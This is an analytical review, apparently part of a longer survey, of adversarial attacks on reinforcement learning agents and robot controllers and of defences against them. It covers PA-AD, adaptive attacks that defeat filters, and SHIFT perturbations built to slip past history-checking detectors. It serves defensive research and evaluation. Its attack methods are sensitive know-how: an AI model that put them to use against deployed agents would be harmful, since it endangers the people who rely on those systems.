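One explanation for this mixture is that hardening moves an agent's weak spots from fine detail to broad patterns. A Fourier transform splits an image into patterns of different spatial frequency. High frequencies are detail that alternates from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are gradual variation, such as one side of the screen being lighter than the other.

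In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) used Carlini and Wagner's attack to look for the smallest perturbation that would change an agent's preferred action, altering each pixel by at most one brightness level. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations had a larger share of their energy at low frequencies for agents with the smoothness penalty than for ordinary agents. Korkmaz concludes that hardened agents "may be more sensitive" to low-frequency perturbations.

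The caution is justified, because this shift could occur without any new weakness. Suppose an agent's choice between two actions responds linearly to a fine chequered pattern with strength 10 and to overall brightness with strength 2. The shortest perturbation that flips the choice mixes the two patterns in proportion to those strengths. The energy in each pattern is proportional to the square of its strength, so 100/104, or 96 per cent, is in the fine pattern. If hardening cuts the first strength from 10 to 1 and leaves the second at 2, the shortest perturbation has 80 per cent of its energy in overall brightness, although the agent is no more sensitive to brightness than before.

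The spectra therefore show which weakness remains, but only a direct test can show whether it has grown. Korkmaz's brightness test suggests that it has. Blur also fits this account, because it removes fine detail, which a hardened agent should rely on less. Compression is harder to explain, because it also removes fine detail, yet Korkmaz lists it among the changes that hurt hardened agents more.

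Korkmaz also tested how agents depend on single pixels. For each pixel, Korkmaz set its value to zero, checked which action the agent now preferred, and recorded the loss, which is how far that action's Q-value falls below the originally preferred action's in the unchanged frame. To measure how widely the losses spread over the image, Korkmaz divided their sum by their Euclidean norm. If N pixels matter equally and the others don't matter, this ratio is √N, so its square gives an equivalent number of equally important pixels.

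| Game | Ordinary agent: ratio | Equivalent pixels | Hardened agent: ratio | Equivalent pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 2,887 | 20.5 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 1,475 | 4.9 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 1,099 | 11.3 | 128 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2,480 | 2.0 | 4 |

The hardened agents' losses are concentrated in far fewer than the 7,056 pixels in a frame, which could make an agent fragile if an ordinary change affects those pixels. But the ratio measures only how the losses are spread, so a hardened agent could have a low ratio and still lose very little overall.

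### A robot that follows people

More evidence comes from two studies of robots and simulated cars. The networks controlling them learned from labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning. People supplied the right answer for each input, and the network learned to reproduce it.

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network uses camera images to detect gestures that switch the following mode on or off. A second network receives 541 distance readings from a laser scanner and selects one of seven movements.

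The study classifies a controller's errors by where they occur. In each category, an answer counts as an error when its loss, which measures how wrong it is, exceeds a threshold η.

- In a **transient error**, the loss exceeds η at one input but stays below η at all other inputs within a small distance of it. The robot misreads one camera frame and reads nearly identical frames correctly.
- In a **systematic error**, the loss exceeds η on every input in the data.
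- In a **conditional error**, the average loss exceeds η on one part of the data and stays below η on the rest. The robot might fail only when it drives forward, for example.

Lechner and colleagues hardened the second network with a generalisation of adversarial training. They defined safety domains, sets of inputs that must all receive an acceptable answer. One domain contains scans with an object less than 20 centimetres ahead, for which the network must never choose to drive forward. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a weighted penalty for the worst loss in each domain. Adversarial training is the special case in which each domain consists of all inputs within ε of a training example.

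Their Theorem 1 concerns a network whose training has pushed the worst loss in every domain down to a threshold δ:

expected loss inside the safety domains ≤ expected loss outside them

The proof is short:

1. Inside a domain, no loss exceeds the worst loss there, which is at most δ.
2. Outside the domains, the expected loss is at least as large as the average training loss. This is an assumption, based on the fact that networks usually do worse on new data than on training data.
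3. The average training loss is at least δ. This is also an assumption, meant to exclude tasks that are trivially easy to learn.

The theorem also assumes that the domains are bounded and never contradict the training labels. Most of its content is in the third step of the proof, which needs a slightly stronger assumption than Lechner and colleagues make. They assume that δ is no larger than the total training loss, including the penalty, but the proof requires δ to be no larger than the ordinary part of that loss alone.

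Even if the proof is repaired, the theorem can't show that hardening increases errors outside the domains, because it compares two regions for a single network rather than a hardened network with an ordinary one. To address that question, Lechner and colleagues also assume that a network's error on one input doesn't depend on distant training data and that retraining doesn't change the expected errors. If both hold, any extra errors from hardening should lie just outside the safety domains. For the robot, that means scans in which an object is near but not dangerously near.

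The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Lechner and colleagues trained the second network at three levels of strictness and tested it in seven scenarios, such as driving round a table or through a narrow hallway.

| Training | Accuracy on validation data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1: three neighbouring readings show a close object | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
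| Level 2: one reading is enough | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3: as level 2, with a wider range for the other readings | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The networks at levels 1 and 2 failed only while driving forward, near the border of the safety domains, as the theory predicts. But an attacker could make the ordinary network drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres in front of it, and the hardened networks were immune to this attack.

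Lechner and colleagues used FGSM when training the gesture network. Over seven scenarios, the robot misread two gestures after ordinary training, two after training with a budget of one brightness level, and 18 with a budget of two. They describe these errors as transient because the errors were spread over all the scenarios.

These results show a loss of general competence more clearly than a loss of tolerance for unusual conditions. The gesture network's accuracy on ordinary validation images had already fallen from 98.4 to 71.9 per cent at the larger budget. Misread gestures increased most when the person simply moved forwards and backwards (from one to five), when the robot was meant to stay idle (from one to four) and when the person wore a surgical mask (from none to three). In direct sunlight, they rose only from none to one.

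### Driving in autumn and at night

A follow-up study, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), separates the two kinds of loss better because it tested controllers in seasons missing from their training data. It tested 456 models on three tasks to see whether newer techniques had made adversarial training more practical. These included larger networks, smoother activation functions and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

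In the driving task, networks learned to predict the curvature of the road from camera images recorded in summer and winter while a person drove. Lechner and colleagues trained each type of network with attack budgets from 0 to 8 brightness levels, then ran 100 simulated drives in each of four conditions for each combination of network and budget. A drive counted as a crash if the car left the road.

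In summer and winter, most of the networks with ordinary training completed all 200 drives without a crash. The larger convolutional network and the vision transformer tolerated heavier adversarial training than the baseline, but no network trained at the largest budgets drove safely. In autumn and at night, no adversarially trained network of any type coped, and the damage was greatest in autumn. Ordinary training gave the best results in all four conditions.

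The contrast between seasons suggests that hardening made the drivers less tolerant of a change in scenery, in addition to making them drive worse on familiar roads. This is the result in these two studies that most closely parallels Korkmaz's brightness result.

The results on the gesture task are more favourable. Lechner and colleagues collected 459 new images meant to resemble real use of the robot. They measured accuracy on these images without an attack, and robust accuracy on the validation images under an attack of eight brightness levels. Each figure averages five training runs. One of the techniques, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), also disturbs the network's weights during training.

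| Network | Training budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0 | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| | 1 | 18.9% | 86.1% |
| | 2 | 55.3% | 76.0% |
| Small vision transformer | 0 | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| | 1 | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | 2 | 48.0% | 83.3% |
| Large vision transformer | 0 | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| | 1 | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| | 2 | 67.1% | 89.6% |
| | 8, with AWP | 89.7% | 88.9% |

For the largest network, hardening at a budget of 1 raised accuracy on the new images by about 4 points. The gain is roughly two standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a loss. With AWP, the same network reached almost 90 per cent on both measures. The small vision transformer with ordinary training remained the most accurate on new images but had almost no resistance to attack.

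The study's abstract states that the loss of accuracy from adversarial training outweighs the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude". Measured in percentage points, the gesture results don't support this. At a budget of 2, ResNet50 loses 17.5 points of accuracy on new images and gains 53 points of robust accuracy. The body of the paper more narrowly compares the accuracy lost to adversarial training with the few points that the newer techniques recover. Even then, ten to one looks too high for the laser-guided robot. At safety level 2, hardening lowers the smallest network's accuracy by 6.9 points, and making the network 16 times larger recovers 2.2. An operator may still care more about the lost accuracy than the robustness, since the robot relies on its clean accuracy all the time.

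Some of this should carry over to reinforcement learning. Like reinforcement learning agents, these controllers take actions that affect what they observe next, so one bad steering decision leads to an unfamiliar view of the road. The size of the loss may differ, however. A network trained on careful human driving sees few examples of a car drifting off the road, whereas a reinforcement learning agent makes such mistakes in training and may learn to recover from them.

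### Objects in unexpected places

The last kind of change affects the environment itself. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. Before a game began, they made at most three small changes, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. They chose the changes at random or with an attack designed to mislead the agent. The agent observes the altered kitchen correctly, so this isn't an observation attack.

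They trained PPO agents in several ways. The table averages their scores over the six kitchen layouts.

| Training | Standard kitchen | Random changes | Changes chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting states | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Boosted Adversarial Training | 418 | 249 | 164 |

The ordinary agents lose seven-eighths of their score when there are a few stray onions and dishes in the kitchen. Wang and Liu conclude that existing methods such as RADIAL are unsuitable for this problem. RADIAL's scores are low, but on average they are higher than the ordinary agents' scores once anything in the kitchen has changed. RADIAL did better in four of six layouts under random changes and in five of six under the attack. Under random changes, only two of the differences are clearly larger than chance would explain,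 and both favour RADIAL. If we substitute the changed kitchen for the observation attack, claims (a) and (b) are both false on average.

RADIAL's main drawback is that it scores a third less than ordinary training in the standard kitchen. The ordinary agents had extra training, which may explain part of that gap. RADIAL helps only slightly elsewhere, which is understandable because Wang and Liu trained it for perturbations of up to 1/255. If the observation marks an onion on a counter by changing a 0 to a 1, that change is 255 times as large as the largest perturbation in that training.

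The two other methods train agents on altered kitchens. Boosted Adversarial Training, which Wang and Liu propose, first uses supervised learning to teach the agent to act in an altered kitchen much as it would in the standard one. This stage is needed because an agent that scores nothing in an altered kitchen has no reward to learn from. The agent then continues with reinforcement learning in a mixture of standard and altered kitchens. This training also raised scores in the standard kitchen. However, Wang and Liu tested the agents only on the kinds of changes used in training, not on others such as a rearranged counter.

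*Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Aware Adversarial Data Augmentation* also reports a benefit from adversarial data. Its method uses the agent's current policy to generate altered training data, then mixes them with the originals. The resulting agents generalised well from limited training data. The method was meant to widen the agent's experience rather than to keep its actions steady under small perturbations.

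## Would stronger attacks reverse the comparison?

Stronger attacks can reverse the comparison in claim (b). They lower A₀, the undefended agent's return under attack, but don't affect C₁, the defended agent's return when nobody attacks. If the attacker always finds the most damaging perturbation, a larger budget never raises A₀, because the attacker can still choose any smaller perturbation. Claim (b) can therefore change only once as the budget grows, from true to false. Claim (a) is harder to predict because a stronger attack also lowers A₁.

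### One agent under seven attacks

The choice of attack can matter as much as the budget. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested seven attacks on an undefended DQN agent playing the Atari game RoadRunner. Every attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness level. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes.

| Attack | Aim | Return |
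|---|---|---|
| None | | 46,278 |
| Random noise | None | 44,725 |
| One gradient step (FGSM) | Make the preferred action less likely | 17,012 |
| Ten gradient steps with momentum | The same | 15,823 |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | Change the policy's output as much as possible | 36,074 |
| Lowest Q-value | Induce the action that the agent rates worst | 5,765 |
| Learned adversary | Minimise the return over the whole episode | 43,615 |
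| PA-AD, also learned | The same | 0 |

The attack damage to this agent is 3 per cent with random noise, 63 per cent with FGSM and 100 per cent with PA-AD. A defence that reduced the clean return by a tenth would look more harmful than the attack if the agent were tested only with random noise, but much less harmful if it were tested with FGSM or PA-AD.

### Attackers that plan ahead

Most of these attacks treat each step separately, so they can miss the worst outcome for the agent. Suppose an agent can stop now for 8 points, or carry on to a junction where one turn earns 10 points and the other earns nothing. The agent prefers to carry on, so an attacker who opposes its preferred action makes it stop, and it earns 8. An attacker who plans ahead lets it carry on and misleads it at the junction, so it earns 0. Sun, Zheng and colleagues use an example of this form, without these numbers, to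 prove that opposing the preferred action isn't always the strongest attack.

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) introduced an early planning attack, which lures the agent towards a state the attacker chooses. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues turned the search for the worst-case attack into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. When the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment and learn as the second agent in ATLA does, with the negative of the agent's reward as its own. The best policy for this problem is the most damaging attack the budget allows.

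A learned adversary needs no gradients from the agent's network, and it can exploit weaknesses that don't come from neural networks. Zhang and colleagues show this in a small grid world where the agent follows an exactly computed policy. The attacker can only shift the agent's observed position to a neighbouring cell, yet this is enough to drive the agent into a trap repeatedly.

In practice, a learned adversary's strength depends on how well it is trained. The RoadRunner adversary had to learn to produce whole images, and it did little more damage than random noise. PA-AD has an easier task because it learns only which action to induce, then uses a gradient calculation to find a suitable perturbation. On the simulated robot Walker, Sun, Zheng and colleagues tried 216 settings for the ordinary learned adversary. Most left the agent with 4,000 to 4,500 points, close to its clean return of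 4,472, and only one brought it down to between 1,000 and 2,000. A tester who tried only a few settings could easily conclude that the agent was robust when the attacker was poorly trained.

### How the verdict changes

In the same study, both claims depend on the attack and its budget. In BankHeist without an attack, an undefended agent trained with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, earned 1,228, while an agent trained in alternation with a PA-AD attacker earned 1,076.

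| Attack | Undefended, ε = 1/255 | Defended | True claims | Undefended, ε = 3/255 | Defended | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1,223 | 1,055 | (a), (b) | 1,064 | 1,026 | (a) |
| Against preferred action | 972 | 957 | (a) | 697 | 842 | none |
| MAD | 1,095 | 1,069 | (a), (b) | 913 | 967 | none |
| Learned adversary | 1,132 | 1,045 | (a), (b) | 928 | 976 | none |
| PA-AD | 436 | 862 | none | 284 | 757 | none |

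At the smaller budget, the defence seems to make the agent perform worse under every attack except the strongest. At the larger budget, it helps against every attack except random noise. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance over 50 episodes, but the gaps under PA-AD are far too large for that.

Averaging over attacks can hide such a reversal. Another agent in this experiment was trained against MAD. At 3/255, it averaged 627 over the five attacks, compared with 777 for the undefended agent. Under PA-AD, however, it earned more than the undefended agent, 403 to 284. An attacker who can choose will use PA-AD, so the average gives too much weight to the other attacks.

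The same pattern appears in HalfCheetah, where claim (b) held for some training-time defences. Zhang and colleagues report that a PPO agent trained with a smoothness penalty earned 3,632 without an attack, and between 3,028 and 3,624 under six attacks. The undefended agent earned 5,486 under random noise, 1,836 under MAD and −660 under the learned adversary, which made the robot run backwards. Both claims are true for random noise and for an older attack that relies on the agent's value estimates, but false for the other four attacks.

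Stronger attacks also expose weaknesses in the defended agents. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, the early smoothness methods didn't withstand stronger attacks because their designers had no practical way to build an adversary that considers long-term reward. On Walker, the smoothness penalty raised the return by 1,822 points under the ordinary learned adversary but by only 238 under PA-AD. The penalised agent still did better than the undefended one under PA-AD on all four robots that Sun, Zheng and colleagues tested.

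These results cast doubt on one of the clearest cases of claim (b). In *Breaking the Barrier*, smoothing left the RadialDQN agent with about a third of its clean score, averaged over three games including RoadRunner, while a PGD attack with a budget of 0.01 did no harm. Sun, Zheng and colleagues used PA-AD to attack a DQN agent trained with the same defence, RADIAL, in RoadRunner. A budget of 1/255 (about 0.004) barely lowered the agent's return, from 39,102 to 38,214, but a budget of 3/255 (about 0.012) lowered it to 1,366. If the attacker used PA-AD, claim (b) would therefore probably fail in RoadRunner at a budget only slightly above 0.01, though the two studies may not have tested the same network.

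### Are the Highway drivers robust?

RoAd-RL's attacks hardly affect its Highway drivers, so even a small loss from a defence exceeds the attack damage. The drivers may be robust, or the attacks may be weak. All three attacks increase the policy's loss at a single time step, and none is optimised over later ones. PGD takes only ten gradient steps of size ε/10, whereas Sun, Zheng and colleagues used 30 steps of that size to test hardened Atari agents. The attacks on the SAC driver also had the tighter ℓ2 limit.

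We can estimate how strong an attack would have to be to reverse claim (b) for this driver if we assume that each filter lowers the score equally with and without an attack. This assumption is plausible because the attacks have no measurable effect.

| Defence on the SAC driver | Share of return an attack must remove |
|---|---|
| Rounding | 2% |
| Averaging or median | 46% |
| Outlier clipping | 69% |
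| Detector | 84% |

PA-AD removed at least 82 per cent of the undefended PPO agent's return on each of the four simulated robots. Its ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, which allowed much larger perturbations than the SAC driver faced. Attacks can also hurt Highway drivers, as FGSM removed four-fifths of a DQN driver's return in the 2025 ensemble study. A stronger attack could therefore plausibly reverse the comparison for averaging, and perhaps for clipping. Training a learned adversary against the same SAC driver, within the same budgets, would test this directly.

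The comparison is harder to reverse for the landers. With the detector in place, the DQN lander averages roughly −550 points, so an attack would have to push the undefended lander's average below that to do more harm than the detector.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

The stronger attacks considered so far are only better at fooling the policy. An adaptive attacker also knows which filter is in place and targets the filter and the policy together. In RoAd-RL, the attack function receives the observation, the policy, the budget, the step and a random seed, but not the defence. Nothing in the paper by Mohan and colleagues indicates that their attacks account for the defence either.

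The measured benefits of these defences may be too high. Averaging helped the SAC lander under PGD, for example, but that attack wasn't designed to survive averaging. An adaptive attacker could look for perturbations that reinforce one another over the three steps instead of cancelling. Against added noise, it could look for a perturbation that works on average over many random draws. Against RoAd-RL, it might be enough to trigger the detector, since the frozen observation could then harm the agent.

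An attacker who knows the defence can do at least as much damage as one who doesn't, because the ordinary attack is still available. Adaptive attacks can therefore erase a defence's measured benefit, but they can't turn a measured harm into a benefit unless the undefended agent also faces a stronger attack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, designed attacks for particular published defences of image classifiers and broke many that had looked effective in their original tests. Simple filters still fail in this way. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested filters for AI agents that process images of web-shop pages. Replacing an attack that did not account for the defence with an adaptive one reduced accuracy from 40.0 to 8.3 per cent for agents protected by JPEG compression, and from 39.6 to 12.1 per cent for agents protected by added noise.

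Compression and rounding give an attacker no useful gradient. Attackers commonly get around this by computing the gradient as if the filter returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that this works well against averaging, blurring and JPEG filters for images, whose output stays close to their input. It works much less well against diffusion models, which alter even clean images considerably. This doesn't prove that diffusion models are secure, because the attack approximates them poorly.

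### Adaptive tests on reinforcement learning agents

In all 40 conditions of the adaptive test described earlier, the agent defended by Xiong and colleagues' detector and denoiser scored higher under the adaptive attack than the undefended agent did under the ordinary one. The relative margin was smallest for the PPO walker, which scored about 3,880 points with the defence and 3,510 without it.

Some of the adaptive attacks were clearly too weak, though. Under one of them, the defended TD3 Hopper agent's return was about 3,620, slightly more than it earned with no attack and 63 per cent more than the 2,219 it earned under the ordinary attack. An attacker could have used the ordinary attack instead. A better test would report the lower of the two returns under attack in each condition, as *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* does with accuracy.

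Defences also did badly in two other adaptive tests described earlier. One of the denoisers that Luu and colleagues tested made the agent perform worse on Inverted Pendulum, and smoothing didn't help the plain DQN agent in *Breaking the Barrier*.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* goes further by dropping the usual budget and assuming that the attacker knows the policy, the true state and every defence in place. It mainly argues that many defences look strong because attacks with a budget rarely change what an image means. In a simulated street scene, a PGD attack of 15/255 adds visible noise but leaves the pedestrians where they are. The paper's attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate a realistic street without the pedestrians. One version of SHIFT stays close to the true scene, and another shows the agent a consistent but imaginary journey.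 Both aim to fit the agent's recent observations so that a detector that checks the history does not flag them.

The paper reports that SHIFT lowers returns by more than half in various environments and breaks all known defences. Rounding or averaging would remove little from SHIFT's images, because the false content looks like an ordinary observation. However, this attacker is far more powerful than one who can change each pixel by only a few levels, so the result is little evidence of how the filters perform against weaker attackers.

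### The case for the defences

RoAd-RL also tested its defences under unfavourable conditions. Mohan and colleagues used one setting per defence for both tasks, although a lander and a car differ in speed and in the scale of their observations. They trained the policies without the filters, which they added only at run time. A careful engineer would tune each defence for each task and train the policy with the filter in place. The attacks seem to have used default settings too, so better tuning could change the results in either direction.

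Tuning could plausibly remove much of the harm. With 8 bits instead of 4, the largest rounding error on a range from −1 to 1 falls from 0.067 to 0.004, which is less than the smallest attack. Averaging two observations instead of three halves the delay. A higher alarm threshold, or a limit on consecutive replacements, could stop the detector from freezing the agent's input. Training with the filter in place would let the policy adapt to any remaining distortion.

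But a less harmful setting doesn't necessarily protect the agent better. At 8 bits, the permitted values are so close together that an attack of 0.05 spans more than six gaps, and most of it gets through. Every filter also has a setting at which it does nothing, such as a window of one observation or a threshold that no observation can reach, so tuning can always remove the harm by effectively switching the defence off. To show that a defence works, researchers would have to find a setting that raises the return under attack, then test it again against an attacker who knows that setting.

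Some problems would remain even then. The SAC driver loses nothing on Highway under RoAd-RL's attacks, so a perfectly tuned filter could at best do as well as no filter. Retraining couldn't restore discarded information, and a perfect detector that falls back on the last clean observation would still freeze the agent's input during a constant attack.

### Findings that survive both corrections

At the tested settings, a defence reduces an agent's clean reward by the same amount however strong the attacker is. The best-measured example is smoothing in the Atari games, which removed more than half of every agent's clean reward. Averaging very likely reduced clean reward on Highway too, although this is inferred from scores under attack. Tuning might reduce either loss, so these findings apply only to the settings and agents tested.

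Claim (b) holds only for specified attacks and budgets. RoAd-RL's Highway results support it for FGSM, PGD and JSMA with budgets of up to 0.05, but they don't show that the defences would harm the agent more than a capable attacker could. The benchmark's one large gain, from averaging on the SAC lander, is also provisional until someone repeats the test with an adaptive attack.

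## When is a defence worth switching on?

A defence that lowers reward in clean episodes and raises it in attacked ones increases average reward only if attacks are frequent enough. The four returns defined in the first section determine how frequent they must be. The answer changes if the operator cares more about the worst episodes than about the average, or if attackers respond to the defence.

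### The break-even attack frequency

Let C be the defence cost, C₀ − C₁, and let B be the defence benefit, A₁ − A₀. Suppose that an attacker tampers with a share p of all episodes. The average returns are then:

- without the defence: (1 − p)·C₀ + p·A₀
- with the defence: (1 − p)·C₁ + p·A₁

The second minus the first is p·B − (1 − p)·C. If C and B are both positive, the defence raises the average return when

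p > C / (C + B)

If C is positive and B is zero or negative, the defence is never worth switching on. Claim (a) therefore rules out, at least for the attack in question, any defence that reduces the agent's performance when there is no attack.

The table applies the formula to published returns from earlier sections. The first row covers the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues, and the second covers Visual Foresight, the run-time defence for Atari games.

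| Agent and defence | Attack | C | B | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN, smoothness penalty | PGD, 1/255 | 4 | 30 | 12% |
| Freeway, DQN, Visual Foresight | FGSM, 0.01 | 2 | 32.6 | 6% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO, RADIAL | MAD, 0.15 | 842 | 2,525 | 25% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO, RADIAL | MAD, 0.075 | 842 | −699 | never pays |
| HalfCheetah, SAC, VALT | Learned adversary, 0.15 | 4,958 | 5,267 | 48% |

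VALT raises the agent's score by more than 5,000 points under attack but lowers it by nearly as much in every clean episode, so it is worth switching on only if attackers strike in about half of all episodes or more.

A lower bound on the break-even share can also be calculated without A₁. If the attack doesn't raise the defended agent's return, C + B can't exceed the attack damage, C₀ − A₀. The break-even share is then at least C, the return lost to the defence when there is no attack, divided by the attack damage. If C is half the attack damage, at least half of all episodes must be attacked for the defence to break even. When claim (b) is true, the ratio is above 1, so the defence can't break even at any attack frequency.

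Operators rarely know p, but the average gain is linear in p, so they need only its expected value. Someone who thinks that attacks affect either 2 or 20 per cent of Freeway games, with equal probability, can use 11 per cent. If both attacks are equally likely, that is just too low to justify the smoothness penalty but high enough to justify Visual Foresight.

### Crashes and deterrence

Average return is misleading if the reward understates the harm of an accident. With the default settings, an agent that crashes in Highway loses at most about 40 points, whereas the harm from a real crash could outweigh the delay from thousands of slightly slower journeys.

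Under FGSM, the 2025 ensemble defence raised the driver's return by 12.5 points and cut the collision rate from 50 to 9 per cent. Its effect on return in clean episodes is unknown, but if it loses 5 points, the break-even share is 29 per cent. Counting each crash as a further loss of 1,000 points raises the benefit to about 422 points and lowers the break-even share to 1.2 per cent. The same penalty applies to crashes that the defence causes, so one extra crash per 100 clean episodes would raise the loss to 15 points and the break-even share to 3.4 per cent.

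The formula also treats p as fixed, although an attacker who learns that an agent has no defence may attack more often. The hardened Freeway agent scores 30 with or without an attack, so the relevant p is how often attackers would strike the undefended agent. An operator who sees no attacks on the hardened agent can't conclude that hardening is unnecessary, since attackers may be staying away because they would gain nothing.

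An operator might be able to deter attacks without using the defence in every game. Suppose that an attacker finds an attack worthwhile only if it does at least 10 points of damage on average, and that an attack on the undefended agent does 34. If the operator uses the hardened agent in 71 per cent of games, chosen at random, an attack does just under 10 points of damage on average, so the attacker has no reason to attack. The operator then averages 31.2 points, compared with 30 for using the hardened agent every time. This fails if the attacker can tell which agent is playing or is willing to attack for less damage.

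### Judging a defence by its worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over a chosen share of episodes with the lowest returns, such as the worst 10 per cent. The table compares CVaR with the ordinary average for Freeway. The comparison gives every game of a given kind the average score for that kind. The hardened agent scores 30 on both measures at every attack frequency.

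| Share of games attacked | Undefended: average | Undefended: worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| 1% | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| 2% | 33.3 | 27.2 |
| 5% | 32.3 | 17.0 |
| 12% | 29.9 | 0.0 |

If attackers strike 5 per cent of games, the undefended agent does better on average, but the hardened agent does much better on CVaR, the average over the worst tenth of games. Using CVaR instead of the overall average lowers the share of attacked games at which the defence breaks even from about 12 to 1.2 per cent, because all the attacked games fall within the worst tenth. On a strict worst-case measure, any possibility of an attack justifies the defence.

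Tail measures can also make a defence look worse than the average does. Suppose a lander earns 200 points in every clean episode and 150 in every attacked one. A detector leaves 98 per cent of clean landings unchanged but freezes the observation in the other 2 per cent, which end at −200. The average clean return falls by only 8 points, to 192, so claim (b) is false by that measure. But the average over the worst 5 per cent of clean episodes falls from 200 to 40, below the 150 that the undefended agent earns under constant attack, so claim (b) is true by the tail measure.

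A drawback of tail measures is that they depend on few episodes. RoAd-RL runs 120 episodes per condition at each attack budget, so the worst 5 per cent consists of six. Mohan and colleagues include CVaR in their software but don't report it in their results. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) also name CVaR and worst-case performance as possible measures, but they usually report performance in the original environment. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) concerns guarantees for such measures.

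### Switching between policies

An agent could avoid much of the loss in score that a defence causes by using the hardened policy only during attacks. In Freeway, an agent that switched perfectly would score 34 points in clean games and 30 in attacked ones. If 5 per cent of games were attacked, it would average 33.8, compared with 32.3 for the undefended agent and 30 for the hardened one.

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces PROTECTED, which uses the returns from earlier episodes to learn which policy to follow. It is designed to keep regret low, where regret is the difference between the agent's return and the return the best single policy would have achieved against the same attacks.

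Liu and colleagues prove that no method can efficiently achieve low regret in every task when regret is measured against all possible policies. In their proof, the attacker makes every state look the same, so the agent has to find the right sequence of actions by trial and error. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million sequences. They therefore train a small set of policies in advance and choose only among those.

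Training starts with one policy and repeatedly adds another that outperforms the existing set by as much as possible against some attacker. During training, the attacker looks for perturbations that widen the new policy's lead, rather than those that do the most damage. The goal is a set with no dominated policies, where a policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker.

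Once in use, the agent chooses with EXP3, a standard algorithm for repeated choices under changing conditions:

1. It gives every policy the same probability.
2. It draws one policy at random and uses it for a whole episode.
3. It divides the episode's return by the probability of drawing that policy. A return of 3,000 from a policy with a one-in-five chance counts as 15,000, which corrects for the fact that the agent tries some policies more often than others.
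4. It adds the result to the policy's running total, raises the probabilities of policies with high totals, and draws again.

With K policies, T episodes and a maximum return of H, the average regret per episode relative to the best policy in the set is at most

2H · √(K · ln K / T)

For five policies and 800 episodes, the bound is about 0.2H, or a fifth of the maximum return. Reducing it to 2 per cent would take about 80,000 episodes. In the experiments, the agents learned much faster than the bound guarantees and found the best policy within 800 episodes.

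The next table gives average returns for four simulated robots, with five policies in each set. WocaR-PPO trains a single policy for the worst case, and PA-AD is the strongest attack in the study.

| Robot | WocaR-PPO: clean | PROTECTED: clean | WocaR-PPO: PA-AD | PROTECTED: PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
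| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

PROTECTED has the higher average in all eight comparisons, although the differences for Hopper without an attack and HalfCheetah under PA-AD could be due to chance. But switching can't account for all of the improvement, because in clean episodes it can at most match the best policy in the set. At least one of the Walker2d policies must therefore itself be much better than the WocaR-PPO policy. Training took about twice as long as for earlier methods, which may have helped. Returns for each of the five policies, with and without an attack, would show how much the switching contributes. The comparison also lacks an undefended agent, so a break-even share can't be calculated from it.

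Liu and colleagues also tested agents in Ant against an attacker who switched PA-AD on and off, periodically or at random. PROTECTED again earned more on average than the methods with one policy. Its guarantee is weaker here because regret is measured against the best fixed policy, not against one that changes whenever the attacker does.

Learning from whole episodes suits a game better than a car, which could crash hundreds of times before the agent finds the right policy. The agent's record of rewards must also be reliable. And a small set of policies may not be enough. Liu and colleagues prove that, in some tasks with only two states and two actions, the number of policies needed doubles with every extra step. In their experiments, however, three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods under PA-AD.

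Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, later trained several policies to steer a drone around moving obstacles, each against a different level of interference with the drone's actions. Their system chooses between the policies using a different signal, how well each one copes with the current attack. It uses discounted Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each policy's performance, draws a value from each distribution and picks the policy with the highest value. It then updates the distributions, giving old evidence less weight so that it can follow a changing attack.

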